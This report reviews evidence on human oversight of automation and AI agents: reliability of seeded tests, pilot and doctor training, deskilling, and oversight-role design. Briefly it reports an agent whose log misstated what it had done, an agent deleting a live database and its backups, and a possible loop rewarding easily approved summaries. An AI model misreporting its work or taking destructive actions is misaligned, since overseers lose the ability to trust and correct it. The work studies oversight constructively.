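Reliability ranges from 0, where the scores are pure noise, to 1, where they contain no error. It also depends on how much people differ in skill, so if everyone were equally skilled, it would be 0 however carefully researchers measured them.

Averaging a person's scores over *k* events leaves the variance of true scores unchanged and divides the variance of errors by *k*. If one event has a reliability of *r*₁, the average of *k* events therefore has a reliability of

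*r*ₖ = *k* × *r*₁ ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*₁]

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. Buser and colleagues cite a reliability of 0.7 as the minimum for a first indication, such as dividing staff into two groups. They recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if a score has consequences for the individual, such as compulsory retraining.

In the air traffic experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, about 15 percent of the variation in response time lay between students. Putting that share into the formula gives these results:

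| Failures per person | Reliability of the average response time | Highest possible correlation with a measure of lasting skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| 6 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| 13 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 23 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

At the experiment's rate of four failures an hour, 23 would take nearly six hours.

The last column follows from the fact that the square of a correlation is the share of variation a predictor explains. A perfect measure of lasting skill would explain all of the variation between people, which is 15 percent of the variation in single response times, and none of the rest. Its correlation with single response times would therefore be the square root of 0.15, or about 0.39. With that correlation, someone in the top half for skill has only a 63 percent chance of being in the faster half on a single failure.

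Weak correlations in takeover research are therefore easy to misread as signs of a useless test. A correlation of 0.2 between a test and a single response time is about half of the possible maximum, and the same test would correlate at about 0.5 with lasting skill. This limit applies only to measures of lasting skill. A measure of fatigue or workload could in principle explain some of the other 85 percent of the variance.

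Some of that 85 percent also comes from differences between the six conflicts. All students faced the same six, so these differences did not favour anyone, and fewer than 23 might be enough to rank the students. But the failures were all of one kind and happened in one session. Ranking people across different kinds of failure and different days would probably take more.

Measuring students' accuracy with a reliability of 0.8 would take roughly 12 failures if they catch about half of the conflicts, and more if they catch nearly all of them. The formula gives only seven failures when it uses the share of variation in catching conflicts that lay between students, about 37 percent. But that share comes from a logistic model, which estimates each student's underlying tendency to catch conflicts. Researchers observe only a catch or a miss each time, which contains less information. With about half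 of the conflicts caught, a rough conversion gives a single catch or miss a reliability of about 0.25, which raises the number of failures needed to about 12.

### Simulated medical emergencies

An anaesthetist's job resembles an overseer's because anaesthetists spend much of their time monitoring a stable patient but must occasionally deal with a sudden crisis. Sinz, Banerjee and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability of simulation-based assessment for practicing physicians*, had 18 practising specialists each take charge of two emergencies simulated with a manikin. All 18 faced a toxic reaction to a local anaesthetic. Ten also faced malignant hyperthermia, a dangerous reaction to anaesthetic drugs, and eight faced hidden internal bleeding. Two trained raters watched a video of each emergency and scored the doctor's technical management and behaviour, such as decision-making and teamwork, on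 nine-point scales.

Doctors' scores in one emergency correlated at only about 0.2 with their scores in the other. The researchers had expected behaviour to carry over from one emergency to the other better than technical management, but it did not. They concluded that reaching a reliability of 0.7 would take more than 20 emergencies with two raters.

The two groups behind that conclusion differed greatly. The paper's variance estimates imply that about 10 emergencies would be enough for the behaviour score in the group that faced hyperthermia. In the group that faced bleeding, no number of emergencies would be enough with the same two raters, because they persistently disagreed about which doctors were good. Using different raters for different emergencies would help. Estimates from eight or ten doctors are very imprecise, but neither group's results suggest that one or two emergencies could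 identify the best doctors.

Shorter tests can be more reliable. Sinz and colleagues cite a study of junior trainees that reached a reliability of 0.81 with seven 15-minute scenarios. Trainees may differ more in skill than qualified specialists, which would make them easier to rank. Short scenarios also leave out some of what makes a real emergency difficult, such as a situation that changes over time.

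Raters can agree well about a single performance. In *Competency-based simulation assessment of resuscitation skills in emergency medicine postgraduate trainees*, groups of three raters scored 98 trainees in three simulated resuscitations, and the median reliability of their combined scores was 0.89. But this figure measures only how well raters agreed about a given scenario, and the same trainee may handle the next one quite differently.

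Likewise, if we tested an overseer of AI agents 20 times on dangerous commands, we would get a dependable measure of how well they handle dangerous commands, but we would perhaps learn little about how they handle other cases.

### Fake threats in real baggage

Airports deal with the shortage of real threats by adding fake ones. These are seeded cases, known problems placed in an overseer's work to test whether they catch them. The airport version, threat image projection, inserts a prerecorded X-ray of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray of a passenger's bag, typically in 1 to 4 percent of bags. Screeners press a button when they suspect a threat, and the system immediately tells them whether it had inserted one. If it had, they inspect the bag again without the fake threat. The system also tells them when they miss a fake threat.

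The system records the share of fake threats that each screener detects. European Union rules require screeners who fall below a minimum to take extra training and pass a test before they resume screening, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022).

Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They repeatedly split each screener's results into random halves and correlated the halves across screeners. Reliability rose with the number of projections almost exactly as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts.

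| Reliability | Projections needed per screener |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 to 189 |
| 0.8 | 159 to 324 |
| 0.9 | 357 to 728 |

The lower figures come from the first half-year and the higher ones from the last. This airport projected threats into about 2.9 percent of bags, so each screener had to inspect roughly 5,500 to 11,000 bags to reach a reliability of 0.8. In the last half-year, 82 percent of screeners saw too few projected threats to reach that reliability.

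These figures imply that a single projection has a reliability of 0.01 to 0.02, far below the 0.15 for a single response time in the air traffic experiment. Each projection yields only a hit or a miss, most screeners detect most of them, and the software places the threats at random, so some are much harder to see than others.

Scores became less reliable over the four years because screeners detected more and more of the fake threats. Once nearly everyone scores above 90 percent, it is hard to tell good screeners from very good ones. Hofer and Schwaninger had found the same problem in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (2005). Among 333 screeners of cabin baggage, who had very high detection rates, scores on odd and even days correlated at only 0.33 over seven months. Among 74 screeners of checked baggage, who saw harder images, the correlation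 was 0.70 after one month.

Reliable scores could still measure the wrong skill, such as spotting fakes. Buser and colleagues therefore compared projection scores with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners passed 79 percent of these tests. Compared with a screener who had a 79 percent chance of passing, one whose projection score was one standard deviation higher had a chance of about 85 percent.

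Buser and colleagues also cite earlier research that found a correlation of 0.31 between projection scores and covert test results in one data set and none in another. Unreliable covert test results might explain this. Screeners at the European airport took only two or three covert tests each on average, and even a perfect measure of skill would correlate weakly with results from so few tests.

### What seeded cases can get wrong

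Screeners can sometimes tell when a projected image is fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images, and 34 percent looked unrealistic. Some showed a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and others a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. Images of loose items in a tray looked unrealistic 65 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for images of bags.

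The effect on scores may be small. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested 83 screeners in a follow-up study, *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, and found that threats were easier to detect when they were poorly aligned with the other items. They calculated that fixing the alignment would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7 to 12.8 percent. The calculation does not cover implausible hiding places, which were more common than poor alignment.

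Seeding also makes threats more common than screeners would otherwise expect, which airports want in order to counter the low-prevalence effect. But a score from a seeded job does not show how the same person would perform without seeds. A company that seeded its reviewers' work for one month a year would probably overestimate how much they catch in the other eleven. Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners who only encounter projected threats may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it projected nothing.

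People can also get a high detection rate just by being suspicious of everything. In Hofer and Schwaninger's study, the share of ordinary cabin bags that screeners flagged ranged from 0 to 19 percent. Some of those bags did contain something forbidden, so the system could not count false alarms accurately. The checked baggage system could, because it also inserted images of whole bags known to be harmless.

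The hardest problem to fix is that people can only seed failures they have thought of. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, note that seeded errors only measure how well people detect the kinds of error that someone has seeded. Drawing on real incidents would widen the range, but a critical case may still be the first of its kind.

Seeding also achieves little if nobody collects the results. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found in 2016 that some airports had not reported data on how well screeners identified prohibited items from 2009 to 2014. GAO traced the gaps in threat image projection data to incompatible software and the lack of automatic uploading. The agency in charge of US airport screening also did not systematically look for national trends in its test results.

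### Seeded tests for people who review AI

Experiments on AI oversight have also used known errors, but too few per person to rank individuals. Dissanayake and colleagues gave each programmer two silent defects, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave each participant four wrong answers in their main experiment, and Anthropic showed each tester one dangerous command. With 1,053 testers, Anthropic could estimate the group's detection rate quite precisely, at 12 to 16 percent, but a single response is almost no help in predicting how a particular tester would do next time.

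There is little evidence from other fields. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of AI in intelligence work, calls human oversight the safeguard that is most often proposed and least evaluated. The only directly relevant evidence it found was a test with ten participants, in which expert reviewers judged deliberately misleading threat reports genuine as often as authentic ones.

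*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies plant test cases in their own reviewers' work, and says that no company has publicly shared such a test. According to the paper, Anthropic's automatic monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, and people review about 50 of them. If 3 percent of those 50 were test cases, one reviewer reading all 50 would take more than a year to see 100 test cases. Five reviewers sharing the work would each need more than six years. A company with so few human reviews would have to plant a higher share of test cases, test people outside their normal work, or score only the team as a whole.

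The planted cases must also be harmless if a reviewer misses them. Projected bombs exist only on a screen, and Anthropic's dangerous commands could not run. A defect planted in working code is riskier, because someone has to remove it before customers use the program.

Reviewers often work with an automatic checker, and a seeded test then measures the person and the checker together. In one example from a mathematical model by Gan and Gan, an organisation detects 99.3 percent of errors while its checker works, but only 21.5 percent when the checker first fails, because its staff have stopped practising. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a company that relies on people as a backup should also test them with the checker switched off.

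Companies can also learn about their overseers from defects they didn't seed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies track defects in work by AI systems and record what kind of human review the work had received, how severe each defect was and how long it took to surface. These are real failures, so nobody can recognise them as fakes, and they include kinds that nobody had thought to plant. But if a defect is never found, the review that missed it is counted as a success, and serious defects may be too rare to compare reviewers. The records may be most useful for choosing which failures to seed next.

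## Does practice prepare overseers for the unexpected?

Critical cases are too rare for overseers to learn much from them on the job, so most of their practice has to come from training. Training can aim to maintain their skill at doing the task by hand, teach them how the system fails, or prepare them for surprise in general. The best evidence that training helps with unrehearsed events is for teaching how the system fails, and it comes from a single session with 20 pilots.

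### Varied and predictable practice

Airline pilots respond less well to familiar emergencies when they don't expect them, possibly because their practice is so predictable. In 2018, researchers at Delft University of Technology and the Dutch research institute TNO tested whether less predictable practice would help. They had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated light twin-propeller aircraft that was largely unfamiliar to them.

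Each pilot flew 14 short practice runs, about half an hour of flying. In six, an engine failed during take-off. In the other eight, the pilot made a low pass over a runway with either a faulty rudder or a failed engine. The ten pilots in the predictable group heard each failure explained beforehand and flew near-identical runs one after another. The ten in the varied group knew only that something would go wrong, and got the explanation after the first of every two runs. The researchers also mixed the types of run for this group and varied the timing of the failure, the side it affected, the wind and the visibility.

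The main test started at a different airport. The right engine gradually lost more than half its power after the start of take-off, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised both failures separately but never together.

Landing was the hard part. When one engine is weak, the stronger one turns and rolls the aircraft, and below about 80 knots the control surfaces can no longer counter this. Pilots normally slow down to land, so they had to foresee the problem and either land fast or come in steeply with little power.

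| | Varied group | Predictable group |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Power in the good engine on slowing to 80 knots | 19% | 56% |
| Share of the last stage flown with helpful uneven power | 46% | 18% |
| Surprise (1 to 5) | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Ease of understanding the failures (1 to 5) | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Time to name the engine failure | 22.0 s | 20.5 s |

All these differences were significant except the last. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in the air, and another four came down somewhere other than the runway. Three pilots in this group added power when they could no longer stop the roll, which made the roll worse. With only ten pilots per group, the true difference in successful landings could be from about 27 to 86 percentage points, but even 27 points would be a large effect for half an hour of practice.

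The researchers' explanation is that people who know what is about to fail only have to carry out a response, while people who don't know have to work out what is happening. Varying details such as the wind may also help pilots learn which details matter, and mixing the failures forces them to choose a response instead of repeating the last one. The experiment changed all of these at once, so it can't show which helped. The varied group took longer to identify the failures during practice, so an instructor who judged the two methods by performance in training could easily have preferred the worse one.

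The pilots also faced a failure unlike any they had practised, in which the airspeed indicator slowly began to read too low. The varied group took 118 seconds on average to identify it and the predictable group 136 seconds, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers included this test mainly to check that the groups were otherwise alike, but it also gave no sign that varied practice made pilots better at handling surprises in general. The groups were small, so varied practice could still have given a real advantage of up to about 50 seconds.

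### Urgent events in familiar and unfamiliar aircraft

Some failures may be hard to handle mainly because they are urgent. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity on pilot trainees* (Peng, Niu and colleagues, 2025) compared urgent and less urgent failures in two simulator experiments. The researchers scored how far the aircraft strayed from its assigned heading, altitude and speed, so a higher score is worse.

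In a single-engine aircraft they knew well, 27 trainees scored 0.064 when some instruments failed and 0.073 when a sudden tailwind made it stall. In a less familiar twin-engine aircraft, 25 trainees scored 0.040 both on a normal flight and when instruments failed, but 0.194 when an engine failed. The engine failure also raised their heart rate and anxiety.

Peng and colleagues plausibly conclude that familiarity reduces the effect of an urgent event, but the two experiments also used different urgent events and flying tasks. An engine failure pushes a twin-engine aircraft off course whoever is flying, so part of the higher score may reflect the aircraft rather than the trainee. The paper also reports identical flight hours for both groups, to the second decimal place. This looks like a copying error and makes it hard to check whether the groups had similar experience.

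These experiments did not vary training, so they can't show that it would have helped. But the instrument failure barely affected performance in the twin-engine aircraft, which suggests that how a person handles minor faults in practice may be a poor predictor of how they will cope with an urgent one.

### What people can learn about monitoring

Training a response helps only if the overseer notices the failure. In *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020) reviewed training in aviation, medicine, air traffic control, driving and sport for NASA. They recommend teaching pilots to understand the situation and plan their workload. They advise against training pilots to be more vigilant, follow a fixed pattern of looking at the instruments, or get better at switching their attention.

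Vigilance is a poor target for training because people can't sustain their attention for long, even when they try harder. This is consistent with the Volvo test-track experiments, where reminders to keep watching did not prevent crashes. Eye-tracking studies have found a few patterns in how pilots scan the basic flight instruments, but none that describes skilled monitoring of a whole cockpit. Skilled pilots look wherever they expect to find information that matters at that moment.

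Expectations are central to this account, because a pilot who doesn't know how fast the aircraft should be descending can't tell from the instruments that the rate is wrong. Mumaw and colleagues therefore suggest that the pilot flying tell the other pilot what should happen next, which instruments will show it, and when to speak up. Pilots can also plan ahead so that other work doesn't pile up when monitoring matters most. They can tie their checks to outside events, such as a call from air traffic control, because people forget checks that depend on memory alone.

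They propose teaching these skills in short cycles of theory, briefing, simulation and debriefing. In the debriefing, discussing how someone reached a decision helps more than telling them whether it was right. This fits the visual search experiments, in which telling people whether each answer was right made them miss more rare targets.

The evidence for whole training programmes is modest. In an airline project called ESSAI, part of the trained pilots' advantage came from untrained pilots getting worse between two simulator sessions while trained pilots stayed the same. Mumaw and colleagues suggest that training may have kept pilots from getting bored or trying less hard, which would be useful for overseers too. But the project tested pilots in simulators, where they knew something was likely to happen.

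### Which flying skills fade

Bainbridge predicted that people who only monitor would lose manual skill and find it harder to recall what they know. Evidence from the cockpit supports her prediction about recall better than the one about manual skill. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) examined how long-term use of automation affects pilots. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, 16 pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation switched off.

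*Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that the pilots still scanned their instruments and controlled the aircraft well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that pilots without automation have to build a picture of where they are and keep updating it, which he called "flat-out intellectual work". Research from the 1970s had found a similar pattern in pilots who took a break from flying, with mental skills declining within months.

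Casner and colleagues tested pilots at only one point in their careers, so their experiment doesn't show how quickly any skill fades. It also can't fully separate the effect of fading from the difficulty of the task, because navigating without a map may be harder than holding a course even for a pilot who regularly practices both.

The distinction is bad news for people who supervise AI agents, because their job has almost no equivalent of steering by hand. They need to be able to hold a program or a plan in their heads and notice when something in it is wrong, which resembles the skills that pilots found hardest to keep.

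### Did AI make doctors worse at finding polyps?

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen while the doctor looks. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) asked whether doctors who have used such a system find fewer adenomas without it than they did before.

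Four Polish clinics introduced the AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The study compared colonoscopies that the same 19 doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The doctors had 28 years of experience on average. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients (226 of 795) before the introduction and in 22.4 percent (145 of 648) after it. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

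This was an observational study, and the AI was not the only thing that changed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards. Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who points out that a heavier workload could have lowered detection by itself. Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead.

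In the same study, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, which is still below their unaided rate before the AI arrived. Either their own skill had declined by more than the AI made up for, or something else, such as workload or a different mix of patients, had lowered detection in all colonoscopies. The study's data don't show which explanation is right. Budzyń and colleagues favour the first, and add that it would mean some trials have overstated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose skills had already declined from using it.

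In a letter, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may have shifted their effort to other parts of the examination, and that this is harmless only if they can still work well without the AI. They recommend scheduled practice with the AI switched off. Budzyń and colleagues reply that their study is hypothesis-generating and call for rigorous trials.

Two other studies have not found the same loss:

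| Study | Unaided detection before AI | Unaided detection later |
|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 22.4%, on days without AI |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 27.2%, after AI was removed |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 36.3%, after AI was removed |
| Japan, one hospital over three years | Not directly comparable | No decline, in rooms without AI |

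The Norwegian figures come from *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), which followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The study counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres instead of adenomas. Neither group's unaided detection changed significantly, but the data are still compatible with a fall of about five points among the experienced doctors.

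Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss in Poland may have been temporary, because the Polish doctors' unaided work was measured while they were still using AI on other days. The Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), makes that explanation less convincing. Doctors there also worked with and without AI during the same period, yet their unaided detection did not decline. But over three years, they could have improved for other reasons, which could hide a loss.

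The Norwegian result may also be a weak test for experienced doctors. The AI did not help them find more polyps while it was on, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

A rapid loss of skill is possible, but these studies are far from establishing it. They also measured what doctors do when they know that the AI is off. In a silent failure, the overseer doesn't know that the AI has failed, so the results provide little evidence about how often doctors miss a polyp that a working AI didn't mark.

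### What carries over, and for how long

Good manual skill is not enough to handle an unrehearsed event. The Delft researchers had all their pilots land in a crosswind without a working rudder, early in the session and again at the end. Both groups improved their control of the aircraft by about the same amount, but in the surprise test one group nearly always landed safely and the other rarely did.

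Learning how a system fails can help people in new situations, at least when those situations combine familiar failures in a new way. But being told about the failures may not be enough. In the Volvo experiments, a class on the car's limits did not prevent crashes, whereas the Delft pilots had to deal with the failures themselves.

It is unclear how long such learning lasts. The Delft pilots faced the surprise test in the same session as their practice. In Norway, the less experienced doctors found polyps in 39.5 percent of patients while the AI was on, but after it was removed, their detection was not significantly better than at the start. Some of them did very few colonoscopies after the removal, so the study could have missed a small lasting benefit. In visual search, the benefit of short bursts of frequent targets may also wear off.

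There is one hint that practice helps people who supervise AI agents. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed more silent defects after seeing their first-round results. The second-round defects were new to them, so they may have learned something general. But they may just have become more suspicious. The experiment also had no comparison group without feedback.

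Training modelled on the Delft experiment would have overseers work through many different agent failures, mixed with correct work and in no particular order. They would be given an explanation of each failure only after trying to diagnose it. The pilots had a big advantage over these overseers, because an engine failure affects an aircraft in much the same way every time. A company may replace the model behind its agent every few months, so what overseers have learned about its failures could be out of date while they still remember it.

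## How should oversight roles be designed in light of this evidence?

Training overseers can't by itself keep up with an agent whose model changes every few months. A company can choose and train better overseers, change the role so that less depends on the overseer, or stop counting human review as a safeguard until someone has shown that it works.

### Choosing and training better overseers

The best reason to select overseers carefully is that people differ so much in how well they catch failures. In Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment, advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17 percent. Training can also help, as it did for the Delft pilots who practised with varied failures. A company can improve both selection and training without redesigning the AI system.

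How much an employer gains from selection depends on how well its test predicts performance in critical cases and on how many candidates it can turn away. If test scores and critical performance follow bell curves and rise together in a straight line, the average gain is

gain = *r* × φ(*z*) ÷ *p*

Here *r* is the correlation between the test and critical performance, *p* is the share of candidates the employer hires, *z* is the cutoff score in standard deviations, and φ(*z*) is the height of the bell curve at that cutoff. If the employer hires the top half of candidates, the cutoff is 0 and the height is about 0.40, so the gain is about 0.80 × *r*. The table gives the gain in standard deviations of critical performance.

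| Candidates hired | Test correlates at 0.67 | Test correlates at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Top fifth | 0.94 | 0.28 |
| Top tenth | 1.18 | 0.35 |

Peltier and Becker found a correlation of 0.67 between students' accuracy on common targets and on rare targets in the same task. Sinz and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.2 between doctors' scores in two different simulated emergencies. If candidates catch 60 percent of critical cases on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, hiring the top-scoring half on a test would raise the average to about 68 percent if test scores had a 0.67 correlation with catch rates, and to about 62 percent if the correlation were 0.2.

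Two average overseers who independently checked every case would together catch 84 percent of critical cases if their misses were unrelated, compared with about 78 percent for a single overseer from the top tenth on the better test. Using two overseers would also double the working hours and increase false alarms.

Many companies can't select overseers. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the person using an AI agent usually has to oversee it as well, so the overseer is whoever needed the work done.

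### Changing the role

Even if a company can select its overseers, the job may make them worse at overseeing. Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument about lost practice to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer".

Overseer fatigue could also make the agents themselves worse. Developers often use signals such as user approval to train and evaluate AI systems. Tired overseers may quickly approve any fluent, confident summary, so training on their approvals could reward agents for writing summaries that are easy to skim. That would make the next overseer's job harder. Mitchell and colleagues describe this feedback loop as a possibility and have not observed it.

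Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents differ from search engines because the user has to authorise actions while a long plan is still under way, rather than judge a set of results. This is their reply to people who expect users to adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. A more serious problem for their position is that most of their remedies are proposals based on research from other fields, and they have not tested whether these help overseers of agents catch more critical cases. They also cite early evidence that users dislike designs that reduce overreliance, so people may look for ways around them.

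### Counting only oversight that works

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that these policies let vendors and agencies avoid accountability for harm that algorithms cause. Green proposes replacing them with "institutional oversight" rather than simply removing the human overseers. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide empirical evidence for any human oversight it proposed. It could adopt the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved this justification through a democratic process.

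Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands shows how much a company can underestimate danger if it counts on oversight that nobody has tested. The automatic checker blocked 89 percent of the commands, and the human testers rejected 14 percent. If an agent attempted 1,000 such commands, the checker would let 110 through. Reviewers who caught 14 percent of those would stop about 15, leaving 95. A company that assumed its reviewers caught 90 percent would expect only 11 to get through, so it would underestimate the danger almost ninefold. The reviewers still do some good, so a company can reasonably employ them as long as it does not count on them. This calculation assumes that people do equally well on commands that got past the checker, which may be harder to recognise.

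The main objection to Green's standard is that the evidence it requires is hard to gather. Ruling out a miss rate above 1 percent takes about 300 catches in a row, so a strict standard could disqualify useful reviewers along with useless ones. Democratic approval also suits a public agency better than a company deciding how to supervise a coding agent, although the company could still show its evidence to a regulator or an outside evaluator.

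How much evidence is reasonable depends on what the company claims its overseers can do. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding forms of effective oversight:

- Handover: people take over when the system fails or reaches its limits.
- Error detection: people spot inadequate behaviour and decide whether to override it.
- Synergy: people intervene on errors and otherwise trust the system, up to the point where the two together do better than either alone.

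Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two performed better alone. Reviewers can catch real errors and still make decisions worse overall by overruling too many correct ones.

A company can combine all three answers. Green's standard is the right one for estimating risk, because an untested safeguard may stop almost nothing. But a company can't learn from it how to make its overseers more effective. Changing the role looks like a more promising way to do that than selecting better overseers, mainly because few employers have a test that predicts well how people will perform in critical cases.

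### Less automation and regular manual work

In laboratory tasks, people tended to recover better from a failure when the system had been doing less of the work, especially if they were still choosing the actions. An AI agent could therefore offer several options for a consequential step and let the overseer pick one. Overseers could also record their own decision before they see the agent's, because people are more likely to agree with a recommendation they see before deciding. Mitchell and colleagues recommend both measures.

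Less automation slows down every ordinary case. For example, an agent might do 10,000 tasks, 10 of which contain a critical failure. If a less automated process takes five minutes longer per task and overseers catch 60 percent of the failures instead of 40, the company spends about 830 more hours to catch two more failures. That is worthwhile if the failures can kill someone, but not if they only waste an afternoon. So it makes sense to reduce automation only for the kinds of action that can do serious harm.

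Reducing automation may have only a limited benefit. In Griffiths and colleagues' air traffic experiment, students with less automation responded faster when it failed but did not resolve significantly more of the conflicts it missed.

Regular work without the AI could help overseers keep the knowledge they need to judge its output. The evidence that such knowledge fades is mixed for doctors and somewhat stronger for pilots' mental skills. The loss of output may be modest. If an agent triples a developer's output, working by hand one day in ten reduces total output by about 7 percent. In medicine, patients may be harmed if doctors miss more without the AI. It is unclear how much manual work is enough.

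### Limits on workload and shift length

In the same air traffic experiment, students missed more conflicts when their workload was above their own average. This is the best direct evidence for limiting workload, but many overseers have heavy workloads. Green, quoted in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), says that people who oversee algorithms such as Gmail's spam protection have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

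Mitchell and colleagues propose enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts, so that no one has to supervise a long-running agent alone. This takes more staff, and each newcomer has to find out what the agent has been doing. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, many participants wanted to leave the agent running while they did something else, but one described a similar problem, saying it was hard to go back after missing a point.

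The best shift length is unknown. Bainbridge's figure of half an hour comes from tasks in which very little happened, and Anthropic's experiment can't show whether long sessions made its testers careless.

A company could relieve overseers when their behaviour changes, instead of fixing a limit in advance. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, reviews that take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex, and overseers who no longer ask for more information when the stakes rise. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, that managers could use the data to evaluate performance, and that people may game the measures.

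### Fewer approvals and better tools for checking

Asking people for fewer approvals gives them more time for each one and can make problems less rare among the cases they see. For example, an automatic filter might screen 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, and send the 500 most suspicious to a person. If those include 9 of the harmful ones, prevalence rises from 0.1 to 1.8 percent, and the person has 20 times as long for each case. But the tenth harmful action goes ahead without anyone seeing it. If the person would have caught 40 percent of the harmful actions without the filter, they have to catch more than 44 percent of the ones they see with it for the filter to increase the total caught.

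Other ways of reducing the number of approvals also have risks. In Yan's experiment, people who set standing rules blocked fewer of the assistant's unrequested actions than people who approved each action by hand. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the agent finish a logical unit of work and then present all its changes together, so that the overseer can judge related actions as a whole. That is safe only if the agent works on a copy, because otherwise it may delete the database before anyone reviews the changes.

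Better tools for checking an agent's work can save time without improving accuracy, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' interface did. One reason may be that such tools often repeat the agent's own account. In their first study, one participant used an agent to order a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The participant believed the log, which listed all three items as added to the basket, but only two were there.

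A tool that checked the contents of the basket would have caught this. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend comparing agents' summaries with the raw logs of their actions. Someone has to build and maintain such checks, and overseers may stop looking once a check has passed. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also found that people's idea of a correct result often changed while the agent was working, so checks written in advance can't cover every requirement.

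### More time and reversible actions

Delaying actions or making them reversible gives the overseer a second chance to intervene. A company could hold large payments for an hour, keep deleted files for a month, and store backups where the agent can't reach them. In one case, an agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. Protected backups would probably have saved the data.

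Making actions reversible is probably the most dependable design choice, because it limits the damage even when the overseer misses the problem at first. It can also help with failures nobody predicted. It adds delay and requires storage, however, and some actions can't be reversed, such as sending a password to a stranger. Delay is also dangerous when a fast response is needed, as Uber's one-second braking delay was in Tempe.

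### Separate staff for routine review and emergencies

A company can select and train a small emergency team much more intensively than its whole workforce. The team can practise on simulated failures while others handle routine review. Gaube and colleagues propose a broader division of labour, in which one group corrects individual outputs in real time, another looks for patterns and redesigns or retrains the system, and a third enforces legal and contractual obligations.

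However, a separate emergency team can only respond to problems that somebody has noticed. Noticing is often the hardest part of dealing with a silent failure, and it remains the routine reviewer's job. The team also needs time to find out what the agent has been doing, so this arrangement suits failures that develop over hours better than those that take seconds. The case for separate roles rests on inference, not on experiments comparing them with combined ones.

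Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that the person who approves the work should not benefit from its approval. A developer with a deadline has a reason to let doubtful code through. An outside reviewer has less reason to, but may also know less about what the code was supposed to do.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act leaves most of these design choices to companies. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current rules for providers, the companies that put high-risk AI systems on the market or into service. They must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use, with measures that match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

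- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm the match separately before the organisation acts on it. This rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

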